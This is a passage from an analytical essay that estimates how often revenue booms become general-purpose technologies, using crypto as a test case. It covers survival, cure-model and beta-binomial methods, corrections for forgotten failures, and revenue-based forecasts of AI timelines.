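Cryptocurrencies are digital tokens whose owners are listed on a shared record called a blockchain. Customers pay fees to the exchanges where they trade tokens and to the "miners" who run the computers that confirm transactions in Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency.

Crypto exchanges' revenue from fees has risen sharply twice. In March 2018, soon after the first peak, The Japan Times (2018) published Bloomberg's rough estimate that the ten largest exchanges were taking in up to $3 million a day, or more than $1 billion a year. Opimas' *Crypto Exchanges Leave Traditional Venues in the Dust* estimates that all exchanges together earned $3.4 billion in trading fees in 2020 and $24.3 billion in 2021.

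Trading volume gives a rough idea of exchange revenue after 2021. Volume fell from $25.2 trillion in 2021 to $8.05 trillion in 2023, then rose to about $18.8 trillion in 2024, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto trading volumes rebound to $18 trillion in 2024*. Fees in 2021 were just under 0.1% of volume. At the same rate, exchanges would have earned about $8 billion in 2023 and $18 billion in 2024, or less if competition pushed fees down.

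Miners' revenue is just as large, but customers pay very little of it. Miners took in $340 million in one week of December 2017, according to Voell (2021), and over $15 billion in 2021, according to The Block's *Bitcoin miners generated more than $15 billion in revenue during 2021* (2021). In 2025 they took in about $17.2 billion. Most of this revenue is the value of new bitcoins that the system issues to miners, so it rises and falls with the price of bitcoin. The Block's *2026 Bitcoin Mining Outlook* (2025) puts users' fees at only about 1% of the 2025 total, or roughly $170 million. People do pay for the new coins, but mostly as an investment.

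| | Around the 2017 peak | 2021 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange fees | Over $1bn a year (ten largest exchanges) | $24.3bn | Perhaps $18bn (2024) |
| Bitcoin miners' revenue | $340m in the best week | Over $15bn | $17.2bn (2025) |

Crypto exchange fees in 2021 came to about 0.025% of world output, a quarter of what the entry rule requires. Adding all of the miners' revenue would bring the total to only 0.04%. Crypto therefore fails the main rule but is borderline under the looser threshold of 0.03%, especially since fees on other networks, such as Ethereum, would add to the total. It might also have qualified in a single country where trading was unusually popular, and most of the older booms got onto the list by qualifying in a single country.

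### Whether crypto has succeeded

The blockchain critic Gerard argues that crypto has failed, having shown no prospect of real-world usefulness after ten years of hype. He rejects the reply that it is only going through a slump, because during a slump there is no evidence that a technology will recover. He would want to see working uses that could not have happened without crypto. That standard is sensible, but ten years is a short time to meet it, since electricity had not spread far beyond lighting after ten years either.

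Fortune (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In 2016 Brian Armstrong, who runs the American exchange Coinbase, predicted that blockchain would become a varied industry touching hundreds of millions of people, and Fortune judges that he was right. It adds that Coinbase now earns substantial revenue from services other than trading. This is good evidence for a lasting industry, but not for a general-purpose technology, because a product such as the bicycle can reach hundreds of millions of people without being one.

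The best argument for waiting comes from Armstrong, who expects companies to use stablecoins more and more for payments, helped by new American regulation. Stablecoins are tokens designed to keep a constant value, usually one dollar. Covering Companies (2025) attributes $300 billion of them to Coinbase in late 2025, but that figure matches the entire market. If businesses in most industries paid each other in stablecoins and built new products on them, crypto would have a serious claim to be a general-purpose technology.

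The $300 billion is money people hold, though, not revenue, and most of it could be in traders' accounts. The companies that issue stablecoins earn interest on their reserves, which at 4% would be $12 billion a year. Adding that to the estimated exchange fees gives about $30 billion, still slightly under 0.03% of world output.

Crypto's time limit could run from 2009, when Bitcoin began operating, or from 2017, when customers first paid large sums. Cambridge Judge Business School found that crypto businesses grew by more than 160% in 2017 and that the number of users with verified identities nearly quadrupled. Under the looser threshold, a tenth of the entry size was then about $2.4 billion, and exchange fees probably reached that amount in 2017 or 2018. The mechanical rule therefore favours the later start and a deadline of about 2057. With a ten-year limit, crypto has already failed if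 the limit runs from 2009, but has until 2027 if it runs from 2017.

On this evidence, crypto is a lasting industry, but whether it is a general-purpose technology is undecided. Of the 11 booms on the looser list, 5 (45%) became general-purpose technologies. Adding crypto would lower that share to 42% if it doesn't become one and raise it to 50% if it does.

### Why undecided cases can't be dropped

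Leaving out undecided cases and calculating the rate from the rest works only if successes and failures take equally long to become clear.

Suppose that 20 booms began 20 years ago and that 5 of them will become general-purpose technologies within the 40 years allowed, a true rate of 25%. If customers abandon the failures within ten years but the successes take 30, an analyst who drops the cases still undecided today will count 15 failures and no successes, a rate of 0%. If the successes take 15 years and the failures keep selling until the 40-year deadline, the analyst will count 5 successes and no failures, a rate of 100%.

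The 40-year rule mostly causes the second kind of error. A technology counts as a success as soon as it passes the tests, but a disappointing product that still sells doesn't count as a failure until the 40 years are over. The internet is already listed as a success on the working list, while a narrow product from the same years would still be undecided.

Counting only booms that are at least 40 years old solves this, because each has had the full 40 years to succeed. On the working list, this removes only the internet and leaves 4 successes among 7 booms, which lowers the success rate from 63% to 57%. On a longer list, it could remove many recent booms, which are probably the ones most like AI.

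Giving the base rate as a range keeps every case and requires no assumptions about when the undecided ones will be settled. With 5 successes, 15 failures and 3 undecided cases, the rate is 5 in 23, or 22%, if all the undecided cases fail, and 8 in 23, or 35%, if they all succeed. Dropping the undecided cases gives 5 in 20, or 25%, which amounts to assuming that a quarter of them will succeed.

The bounds become less useful as undecided cases accumulate. With 10 of them instead of 3, the range would be 17% to 50%. The analyst would then need a way to use what is known so far about each boom.

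### Counting the years observed so far

Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They may know that a patient survived for at least three years, but not how much longer the patient will live. In 1958 the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a method that uses those three years instead of discarding the patient's record. For booms, becoming a general-purpose technology takes the place of death in the analysis, so a boom "survives" as long as it has not become one.

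Suppose that among the same 23 booms, the five successes came 15, 20, 25, 30 and 38 years after their clocks started, and the three undecided booms are now 9, 22 and 28 years old. The 15 failures all began more than 40 years ago, so they stay in the count for the full 40 years. Each undecided boom stays in until its present age.

For each year in which a boom succeeds, the analyst calculates the share of booms still in the count that did not succeed that year. The first success comes in year 15. The 9-year-old boom has left the count by then, leaving 22 booms, so the share is 21/22. Multiplying these shares gives the proportion of booms that have not yet succeeded.

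| Year | Booms in the count | Share without a success that year | Share without a success so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 22 | 21/22 | 95% |
| 20 | 21 | 20/21 | 91% |
| 25 | 19 | 18/19 | 86% |
| 30 | 17 | 16/17 | 81% |
| 38 | 16 | 15/16 | 76% |

After 40 years 76% have not succeeded, so the estimated base rate is 24%.

An analyst can easily inflate the estimate by treating failures as undecided cases. Suppose customers abandoned all 15 failures in year 10, and the analyst removed them from the count then, as if their later fate were unknown. Only 7 booms would be left at year 15 and one at year 38. Because that last boom succeeded, the estimate would be 100%. Kaplan and Meier's method assumes that a case leaving the count has the same prospects as those that remain, which is untrue of a product that nobody buys any more.

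Even the 24% estimate may be too low, for a related reason. Customers had abandoned most of the booms in the count well before year 28. The method gives the undecided boom of that age no better chance than the average boom in the count, even though its product is still selling.

A fairer comparison would be with other booms whose products were still selling at that age. Of the 22 booms observed for at least 10 years, 7 had products still selling after year 10. Five of those succeeded and two are undecided, so none of the seven is known to have failed. This suggests a rate of 7 in 22, or 32%. Statisticians call this a competing-risks estimate, because a boom can end in either success or abandonment. It uses more of what is known, but with so few booms it also comes close to assuming that every product still selling after ten years will succeed. It would be better to report both figures.

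### Booms that would never succeed

None of these estimates extends beyond 40 years. To look further ahead, researchers fit a formula to the data, and the simplest one gives every boom the same chance of success each year. A chance of about 0.7% a year matches the 24% success rate after 40 years, and it predicts that 50% of booms will succeed within a century and 97% within 500 years. This formula implies that every boom would succeed given enough time, but some, such as plank roads, would never have become general-purpose technologies.

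Cure models allow for this. The name comes from cancer research, where some patients are cured and will never relapse, however long doctors follow them. A cure model of booms has one group that will eventually succeed and another that never will:

share without a success after *t* years = (1 − *π*) + *π* × *W*(*t*).

Here *π* is the share of booms that will ever succeed, and *W*(*t*) is the share of those successes still to come after *t* years. *W* starts at 1 and falls towards 0, so the expression levels off at 1 − *π* instead of falling to zero.

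*π* is hard to estimate because a boom that will succeed late looks the same for decades as one that never will. Very different values of *π* can match the same 24% after 40 years.

| Share of booms that ever succeed | Share of those successes that come within 40 years | Successes within 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 100% | 24% |
| 40% | 60% | 24% |
| 80% | 30% | 24% |

The dates of the successes help a little. If all five had come between years 15 and 20 and none in the next two decades, the first row would look the most likely. In the example they are spread out, and the last comes in year 38, so more could easily follow. But five dates are far too few to tell which row is right, and adding more 20-year-old booms would hardly help. Researchers would need to follow many booms until long after the successes seemed to stop.

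Analysts can use sales records to classify some products that they can't classify by dates. If customers have abandoned a product, the analyst can put it in the group that will never succeed. The model helps least with products like crypto, which keep selling but haven't spread to most industries.

### A rule to fix in advance

A deadline avoids most of this difficulty, because the analyst only has to estimate how many booms succeed within 40 years, not how many ever will. The rule could have three parts, all written down before anyone looks at the outcomes. The numbers below are only suggestions.

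- **Deadline.** The clock starts when revenue first reaches a tenth of the entry threshold, and runs for 40 years.
- **Test.** The technology succeeds if, in most industries, at least a quarter of firms use it in their ordinary work, it has kept improving, and inventions in at least three industries depend on it. It fails early only if revenue, after inflation, stays more than 90% below its peak for ten years in a row.
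- **Partial credit.** Until then, an undecided boom counts as a fraction of a success, equal to the estimated probability that it will pass by its deadline.

The condition for early failure is strict because revenue can recover. Crypto trading fell by 68% between 2021 and 2023, and a 60% threshold would have classified crypto as a failure just before trading more than doubled. American bicycle output fell by 84%, which would also not meet the condition for early failure, but bicycles would still count as a failure at the deadline. The strict condition leaves more cases undecided for longer, which is reasonable because it helps avoid classifying a technology as a failure too soon.

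Counting each undecided boom by its estimated chance of success is better than counting it as half a success, because most undecided booms probably have less than an even chance. If the three undecided cases among the 23 booms each had a 10% chance, they would add 0.3 to the five successes, and the rate would be 5.3 in 23, or 23%.

The time a boom has spent undecided gives a starting point for its credit. Suppose a quarter of all booms succeed within 40 years, and a tenth of those successes come in the first nine. Out of 1,000 booms, 250 would succeed within 40 years, 25 of them in the first nine. Of the 975 booms that had not succeeded after nine years, 225 would still do so, giving each a 23% chance. If 70% of the successes came in the first 30 years, a boom still undecided at that point would have a 9% chance (75 in 825).

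The analyst then adjusts for what is known about the particular technology. Crypto is about nine years into its boom and people still use it mostly for trading and finance, so its credit should be well below 23%. Perhaps 5% is reasonable, mainly because stablecoins might change how most businesses pay each other. The exact figure hardly matters here, since any credit between 2% and 15% leaves the looser list, with crypto added, at 42% or 43%.

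Who sets the credits matters more. IDC once forecast that sales of virtual and augmented reality headsets would grow by 87% in 2026 and pass their 2021 peak, but in the second quarter the combined market, including glasses, grew by only 5%. People who follow an industry for a living know it best, but may be too hopeful about it. Several judges, some from outside the industry, should set the credits without seeing how each answer would change the base rate. Publishing the credits would let others check them later. If the judges gave 20 booms a 10% chance each and eight succeeded, their other credits would probably be too low as well.

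## Calculating the base rate and its margin of error

The trial list has 8, 11 or 14 booms, depending on the size threshold and on whether Minitel, pagers and dedicated word processors qualify. For each level of success, the raw share is the number of successes divided by the number of booms.

| List | Lasting industry | General-purpose technology | Growth transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working list (0.1% threshold) | 8 in 8 (100%) | 5 in 8 (63%) | 0 in 8 |
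| Looser list (0.03% threshold) | 9 in 11 (82%) | 5 in 11 (45%) | 0 in 11 |
| Looser list with three further entries | 9 in 14 (64%) | 5 in 14 (36%) | 0 in 14 |

The zeros in the last column are uncertain. An analyst who credited railways with the whole effect of steam would count 1 in 8 instead. Steam also took about a century to have its effect, and only four of the eight booms are that old.

The list also lacks electric power. If its early revenue meets the entry rule, adding it would raise the base rate from 5 in 8 to 6 in 9, or 67%.

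### From a count to a range

A base rate estimates the chance that another boom of the same kind succeeds. Eight booms are a small sample for that, so 5 in 8 would need a margin of error even if the working list were a complete record of the past. Five successes in eight could easily come from a true chance of 40% or 80%.

The beta-binomial method turns a count into a range. It is easier to follow with rounder numbers, so suppose that 5 of 20 booms succeeded. Call the true chance of success *p*. Before looking at the data, the analyst draws a curve showing how plausible each value of *p* is. The usual choice is a beta curve, whose height is proportional to

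*p*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1).

The numbers *a* and *b* set the shape of the beta curve. If *p* is the true chance of success, the probability of any particular sequence of *s* successes and *f* failures is *p*^*s* × (1 − *p*)^*f*. Multiplying the beta curve by this probability gives another beta curve, with *a* + *s* in place of *a* and *b* + *f* in place of *b*.

The Jeffreys prior, a common starting curve, sets *a* and *b* to 0.5, as if the analyst had already seen half a success and half a failure. After 5 successes and 15 failures, the curve is Beta(5.5, 15.5). Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is 5.5/21, or 26%. Cutting off 2.5% of the area under the curve at each end leaves a 95% range of 10% to 46%. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.025, 5.5, 15.5) gives the lower limit, and replacing 0.025 with 0.975 gives the upper limit.

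Laplace's rule uses the same calculation but sets both numbers to 1, which makes the starting curve flat. It gives 27% here, so the choice hardly matters. The choice matters more when there are no successes. With 0 successes in 8 cases, the Jeffreys prior gives a mean of 6% and Laplace's rule gives 10%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) warns that the flat starting curve can pull estimates too far towards 50% in small, lopsided samples.

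Introductory textbooks teach a different formula, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors from the observed share. For 0 in 8 or 8 in 8, it gives a range of zero width, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the formula on simulated exams for language models. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% ranges contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) recommends the Jeffreys range or a similar one for samples of up to 40, and prints the limits for every count in samples of 7 to 30 cases.

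Applied to the trial list, the method gives these means, with 95% ranges in brackets.

| List | Lasting industry | General-purpose technology | Growth transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 booms | 94% (74–100%) | 61% (30–88%) | 6% (0–26%) |
| 11 booms | 79% (53–96%) | 46% (20–73%) | 4% (0–20%) |
| 14 booms | 63% (38–85%) | 37% (15–62%) | 3% (0–16%) |

The means in the last column come entirely from the half success in the starting curve, so they should not be quoted as findings. The upper limits are more useful, though Brown and colleagues consider them too low when there are no successes. Their correction raises the limit for 0 in 8 from 26% to 37%, so eight booms without a growth transformation are compatible with a one-in-three chance per boom.

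The range of 74–100% for lasting industries is not believable, because the working list leaves out pagers, Minitel and other products that vanished. The beta-binomial method accounts for random variation in a fair sample, but it doesn't correct for the bias from leaving out failures.

### Putting the missing failures back

If an analyst finds only 40% of failures, each failure on the list has to stand for 2.5 real ones. Brown, Hunnicutt and colleagues (2024), in *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology*, describe this correction for medical studies. It divides each record by the chance that such a record would get into the data. With 5 successes and 15 failures, and detection rates of 95% for successes and 40% for failures, the steps are:

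- successes: 5 / 0.95 = 5.3
- failures: 15 / 0.40 = 37.5
- base rate: 5.3 / (5.3 + 37.5) = 12%.

The correction cuts the rate from 25% to 12%. Only the ratio of the two detection rates affects the result, so 47.5% and 20% would also give 12%. The same correction applies to the range. Converting its limits to odds, dividing by 0.95/0.40 and converting back changes 10–46% to 5–27%. Putting 5.3 successes and 37.5 failures directly into the beta curve would make the range too narrow, because 22.5 of those failures are estimated rather than observed.

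Antidepressant research offers a rare check on the method, because American drug companies must register the trials they plan to use in seeking approval. De Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, followed 105 registered trials. Journals published 52 of the 53 positive trials (98%) and 25 of the 52 negative ones (48%), so 68% of the 77 published trials were positive. Dividing each published count by its detection rate recovers the true share of 50%.

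That reader would have done worse, because the journals presented ten of the published negative trials as positive, with outcomes switched or omitted. The apparent success rate was 62 in 77, or 81%, and correcting it with the same detection rates would lower it only to 67%. Reweighting corrects for missing cases but not for misclassified ones. A list of booms would have the same problem if it included a failed product that people remember as the early stage of a later success.

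### Where detection rates could come from

The rates of 95% and 40% are invented. To measure them for booms, a researcher could search one period completely, as the drug register made possible. For example, they could go through every industry in the American censuses of 1899 to 1909, list all the booms, and check how many were already on a list made from memory. Measuring the overlap between independent lists, as in capture-recapture, is a way to estimate the same thing with less work.

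A measured detection rate would still be uncertain. Suppose the search found 20 failed booms, and 8 of them were on the remembered list. The detection rate would be 40%, with a 95% range of 21–62%. In the example of 5 successes in 20, that uncertainty alone gives a corrected base rate of 7% to 18%. Adding sampling error widens the range to about 4–29%, not much wider than the 5–27% above. If the detection rate has been measured, then, most of the margin of error comes from having so few booms to count.

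Borrowing a rate from another field is much riskier. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (2017) estimates, from replications of published studies, that statistically significant results were over 30 times as likely to be published as others. In research on minimum wages, significant findings of job losses were only about 3 times as likely to be published. If 5 of 20 cases are successes, correcting by a ratio of 3 gives a base rate of 10%, while correcting by a ratio of 30 gives about 1%.

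Detection rates also change over time. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) found that journals had accurately reported 11% of negative trials for older drugs and 47% for newer ones. Each accurately reported negative trial therefore represented about nine negative trials of older drugs, or about two of newer ones. A failed boom from the 1890s probably needs a larger weight than one from the 1990s, because trade magazines and company accounts from the 1990s are easier to find.

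When a quantity hasn't been measured, it is best to try several values for it. Bokern, Rentsch and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying selection bias due to unobserved patients in pharmacoepidemiologic studies* for people with severe Covid-19 who never reached hospital. Death records showed how many of them had died, but nobody knew how many had recovered at home. They recalculated a drug's apparent effect under a wide range of assumptions and described four of them in detail. Someone counting booms has a similar problem, knowing most of the successes but not most of the failures.

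The working list has no boom that failed to become a lasting industry, so adjusting for a detection rate cannot correct it. Zero failures divided by 40% is still zero, and the corrected share of booms that became lasting industries would remain 100% until some failures are found.

### How much each choice matters

The table below starts from the looser list of 11 booms because it includes two complete failures, plank roads and CB radio, and its criteria are loose enough to admit crypto. Each row changes one choice. The correction assumes that a researcher would find 95% of the booms that are as well known as the five general-purpose technologies or crypto, and 40% of the rest. A technology keeps its weight when its grade changes, because a stricter definition doesn't make it less well known.

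| Choice | Successes | Share as found | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting case** | 5 in 11 | 45% | 26% |
| **Entry threshold** | | | |
| 0.5% of the economy | 2 in 3 | 67% | 46% |
| 0.1% of the economy | 5 in 8 | 63% | 41% |
| 0.03%, with three further entries | 5 in 14 | 36% | 19% |
| **Definition of success** | | | |
| Lasting industry | 9 in 11 | 82% | 75% |
| General-purpose, without mobile phones | 4 in 11 | 36% | 21% |
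| Only information technology, counted once | 1 in 9 | 11% | 6% |
| Growth transformation | 0 in 11 | 0% | 0% |
| **Undecided cases** | | | |
| Crypto added as a success | 6 in 12 | 50% | 30% |
| Crypto added as a failure | 5 in 12 | 42% | 25% |
| Only booms at least 40 years old | 4 in 10 | 40% | 22% |
| **Share of lesser-known booms found** | | | |
| 95% (no correction needed) | 5 in 11 | 45% | 45% |
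| 80% | 5 in 11 | 45% | 41% |
| 20% | 5 in 11 | 45% | 15% |
| 10% | 5 in 11 | 45% | 8% |

The base rate depends most on the definition of success, which can move it from 0% to 75%. Much of that range comes from measuring different outcomes, so a reader interested in general-purpose technologies can ignore the rows for lasting industries and growth transformations. For general-purpose technologies, the strictest definition gives 6% and the usual one gives 26%.

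The detection rate affects the base rate about as much, with results ranging from 8% to 45%. Clearer definitions can't settle the detection rate, because it depends on how much of the past has been forgotten, and no one has measured it for booms. Measuring it would improve the base rate more than further argument about crypto, which shifts the result by five percentage points.

Sampling error is just as important. The starting case of 26% has a 95% range of roughly 10–53%, even if every choice behind it is right. Lowering the threshold would add more booms and narrow that range, but it would also bring in smaller and more obscure products. These are harder to find, so a detection rate that suits railways and radio would be too high.

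Changing one choice at a time also doesn't show how much several choices together can change the result. Lash, Fox and colleagues (2014), in *Good practices for quantitative bias analysis*, advise trying a grid of plausible combinations. With the 0.5% threshold and no missing failures, the base rate is 67%. With the list of 14, information technology as the only success, and a 10% detection rate for lesser-known booms, it is about 1%.

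### Booms that succeed or fail together

Personal computers, mobile phones and the internet all depended on cheap microchips, and people bought computers partly to get online. If chips had stopped improving in 1980, all three might have failed. The ranges so far treat every boom as a separate trial, but these three booms, which are among the five successes on the list, provide less evidence than three independent successes would.

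Older booms have similar links. Telegraph companies ran their wires along railway lines, and railways used the telegraph to keep trains from colliding. Adding the telegraph to a list that already includes railways would therefore add less information than adding an unrelated technology. A failure can also help a success. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* recounts that the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, built to carry passengers to the Far East, lost money for years before its buyers used it to lay a telegraph cable.

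Survey researchers allow for such links by calculating an effective sample size. If *n* cases fall into equal groups of *m*, and *ρ* is the correlation between outcomes in the same group, then

effective number of cases = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*).

Suppose the 20 booms in the teaching example form five groups of four, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group. The effective number of booms is 20 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 8. The base rate is still 25%, but its margin of error widens from 10–46% to 6–59%, the same as for 2 successes in 8 booms.

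Nobody knows the correlation for real booms. It could even be negative for rival technologies, since mobile phones succeeded partly by replacing pagers. A simpler check is to merge the most closely related booms. Counting the three information technologies as one changes the working list from 5 in 8 to 3 in 6, and its range from 30–88% to 17–83%. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction for grouped data also gives unreliable ranges in small samples, so both the merged and unmerged results should be reported.

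### An analyst who knows the answer

Even an honest analyst can end up near a preferred answer, because the same history can yield a base rate of 1% or 67% and the analyst already knows which technologies succeeded. Early home video games, at 0.09% of the economy, narrowly missed the 0.1% threshold. A threshold of 0.08%, also easy to defend, would have included them and lowered the raw share from 63% to 56%. The trial list has little protection against this problem, because the people who set its thresholds and 40-year deadline knew how electricity and the internet had turned out.

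The way cases are selected can change the base rate, as two studies of sudden jumps in technological progress show. AI Impacts (2019) found cases partly by asking the public for examples and offering a bounty. It found a large, clear jump in 32% of the trends it investigated, but describes its sample as heavily skewed towards such jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* instead took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors had probably not been thinking about jumps, and found big jumps in 12 (24%). If only a third of those held up under closer study, as its author assumed for one estimate, the rate would be 8%. The author suspected that personal interest in the subject had led to counting too many jumps, and suggested pooling several people's judgements.

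The simplest protection is to write down the entry rule, the definition of success, the deadline and the range of detection rates before collecting any cases. Lash and colleagues recommend such a protocol, with a record of every later change and the reason for it. Medicine provides some evidence that public commitments help. Leading journals began to require advance registration of trials in 2005, and an American law followed in 2007. In de Vries and colleagues' sample, all 25 antidepressant trials that finished in 2004 or later were published, including nine with negative results. Even after registering a trial, researchers often add or drop outcomes without saying so.

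A written rule is a weaker safeguard for booms than for drug trials, because the outcomes are already public when the analyst writes it. Hiding information from the people making the judgements would help more. One person could set the size and growth thresholds from sales figures with the technologies' names removed. Others could grade the technologies from a list that mixed booms with slow-growing products, without knowing which had boomed. The graders would still recognise technologies such as railways, but they would not know how each grade affected the base rate.

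Publishing the grades lets other people catch mistakes. A reader of *A prior for technological discontinuities* noticed that its three categories added up to 60 technologies instead of 50. The figure for doubtful cases has since changed from 23 to 13.

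## What the base rate implies for AI timelines

People who forecast AI timelines from revenue usually choose a level of revenue that AI companies could reach only if AI did a large part of the world's work, then extrapolate from the current growth rate to estimate when revenue will get there. A base rate helps in judging whether fast growth is likely to lead where these forecasters expect, but it contains no dates, so it cannot replace the extrapolation.

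### Extrapolating revenue

In 2025, when AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and tripling annually, one version of the argument began with the work that people can do remotely, worth roughly $20 trillion a year worldwide. If AI did all of it and AI companies kept a tenth of the value, they would earn $2 trillion a year, 100 times their revenue at the time. The number of years needed is

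ln(target ÷ current revenue) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor),

which gives ln(100) ÷ ln(3), or 4.2 years, and a date in late 2029.

If the calculation starts instead from the $105 billion run rate that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by August 2026, revenue has to grow 19-fold. If revenue triples every year, that takes 2.7 years and gives a date in spring 2029. Revenue has grown much faster than the original calculation assumed, but the date has moved by only about half a year, because at that pace even doubling the starting revenue brings the target less than eight months closer.

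The same trend, extended by You and Bye, reaches the size of the world economy in about six years. They call this extrapolation very naive and not a reasonable forecast. They argue that either growth slows within six years or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy. That is hard to dispute, but it gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other.

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) also gives the $20 trillion figure, along with its derivation. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States is a quarter of the world economy, so multiplying by four gives about $30 trillion, which Erdil lowers to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. He uses the full $20 trillion as the revenue that would indicate automation, which is ten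 times the target in the first calculation.

The table gives the number of years from August 2026 to each target, starting at $105 billion.

| How revenue grows | $2 trillion | $20 trillion | 1,000 times current revenue (about the world economy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples every year | 2.7 | 4.8 | 6.3 |
| Doubles every year | 4.3 | 7.6 | 10 |
| Grows by 50% a year | 7.3 | 13 | 17 |
| Grows by 25% a year | 13 | 24 | 31 |
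| Starts at a tripling pace, which drops by 30% with each doubling | 6.3 | 25 | 60 |

The extrapolation assumes a growth rate, and its result depends mostly on that assumption. If revenue keeps tripling every year, a target ten times higher adds only about two years, so disagreement about the share of value that AI companies would keep hardly matters. If growth slows, the same disagreement can add nearly two decades.

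### Revenue as a measure of capability

A more careful approach is to link revenue to what AI can do. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many tests. They found that the leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index:

revenue = current revenue × 10^(points gained ÷ 15).

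In August the index stood at 161 and was rising by 15 points a year. If 161 corresponds to Anthropic's revenue of $65 billion, 176 would correspond to $650 billion. The three forecasters then guess the leading company's revenue when it first has an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the company would sooner fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They use the formula to convert that revenue into a capability level, and their wider model of AI progress to convert the level into a date.

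The advantage is that the forecast can respond to causes, so if companies build data centres more slowly, capability and revenue rise more slowly in the model. But the formula leaves out two other things that affect revenue: profit margins and how many chips a company uses to serve customers instead of training new models. Partly for this reason, the forecasters assume that revenue is growing five- to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's had grown tenfold a year for several years.

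The AI Futures Project, which published the forecast, also tried two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on how long a task it can complete. All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But they chose many of the inputs by judgement and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three independent measurements. Automating coding would also leave the economy far from transformed, since most people don't write software.

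### Revenue as a reason to expect slower change

Erdil drew the opposite conclusion from revenue trends. He preferred to use Nvidia's revenue, since the company publishes quarterly accounts and sells chips to most of the industry. At a constant growth rate, Nvidia would have reached $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 its annualised revenue had risen by about $20 billion every quarter. At that pace it would need 1,000 quarters, or 250 years. Erdil thought this far too pessimistic and chose a path in between, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. The last row of the table applies his rule to OpenAI and Anthropic. The first doubling takes about nine months, and each later one takes 43% longer than the one before.

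Chip sales are an awkward measure here because they reflect AI developers' investment. Erdil's historical precedent is more useful. By his figures, the worldwide revenue of internet companies grew from under $1 billion to $800 billion in the 1990s, doubling every year on average, and then growth slowed by a factor of ten. After inflation, revenue has doubled at most twice since 2000. The slowdown was real, although the $800 billion must cover a very broad group of companies, since American internet advertising brought in only $17 billion in 2006.

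The internet became a general-purpose technology anyway, so a slowdown in AI revenue would not show that AI will remain confined to a few uses. It would, however, push back every date in the table.

Erdil gave a 30% chance that AI would automate all remote work within ten years, and his median was about 20 years. That median also depends on a separate estimate of when the world's AI chips will have more computing power than all human brains combined. He wrote that he would be surprised if AI revenue doubled every year for the next eight years. More than a year and a half later, revenue has grown much faster than that, and the only sign of the slowdown he expected is in the figures for autumn 2026.

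### Who has to explain what

Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, calls revenue growth arguably the most direct evidence that AI will become a large share of the economy within a decade. He doesn't accept that the growth is merely hype, because while investors may well overvalue a company, people who pay for a product and use it every day are less likely to be wrong about its worth. Very long timelines would require growth to slow dramatically, and he thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who predicts this.

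Yarrow Bouchard replied that the same method would show almost any fast-growing company taking over the world economy. Nobody believes such forecasts, because we know what will stop the company from growing. To know whether AI revenue will keep rising, level off or crash, we need a theory of what is causing the growth. "The answer to that question is not in the chart," Bouchard wrote. The revenue so far is also what we would expect from AI that is useful for only a limited range of work.

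Bouchard is right that a trend needs a cause, but a break in a trend needs one too. In the same discussion, Josh You of Epoch AI quoted investor data on software companies whose growth rates fell by a third to a half each time their revenue doubled. A slowdown is therefore normal, and predicting one takes no special theory. But OpenAI and Anthropic had not followed this pattern by then, as both were still growing by more than 100% a year with revenues well into the billions. For the next year or so, continued rapid growth and a slowdown seem to need about equal explanation. As AI revenue approaches that of the largest industries, people who expect it to keep multiplying will have more to explain.

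You and Bye offer a cause for the revenue growth. Revenue can grow because the technology gets better or because more people adopt what already exists. ChatGPT took OpenAI's revenue from $28 million in 2022 to a run rate of $1 billion in 2023, and growth then slowed to a tripling in 2024. Coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, may have produced a second surge after they became good enough in late 2025. If each improvement starts a new round of adoption, total revenue can keep growing quickly even though every round eventually levels off. How long this lasts depends on how many such improvements are left, such as AI that can manage large projects or do office work outside programming, and past revenue is little help in estimating that number.

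The argument from revenue can also become circular. If AI companies could earn $20 trillion only by automating most remote work, a forecast of that revenue assumes the automation and can't be separate evidence for it. The lower target has a different weakness, because companies might reach it without such automation. You and Bye expect that if revenue passes $300 billion by August 2027 and AI then stops improving entirely, wider adoption will still make it a trillion-dollar industry. Revenue of $2 trillion in fifteen years could come from AI not much better than today's, though reaching it within three years would be striking.

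### From a boom to a transformation

The path from AI's revenue boom to a transformed economy has three steps, each with its own probability:

P(transformative AI by a given date) = P(AI becomes a general-purpose technology) × P(it is transformative, if so) × P(it happens by that date, if so).

The base rate of revenue booms is an estimate of the first probability, before considering anything else about AI. Suppose it is 12%, as in the earlier example with 5 known successes, 15 known failures and a correction for forgotten ones. The odds are then 12 to 88, or 0.136. Suppose also that, three years into their booms, half of the technologies that later became general-purpose were already in use in ten or more industries, compared with a tenth of the others. If AI were also in use in that many industries three years into its boom, the likelihood ratio would be 5. Multiplying the odds by 5 gives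 0.68, or a probability of about 40%.

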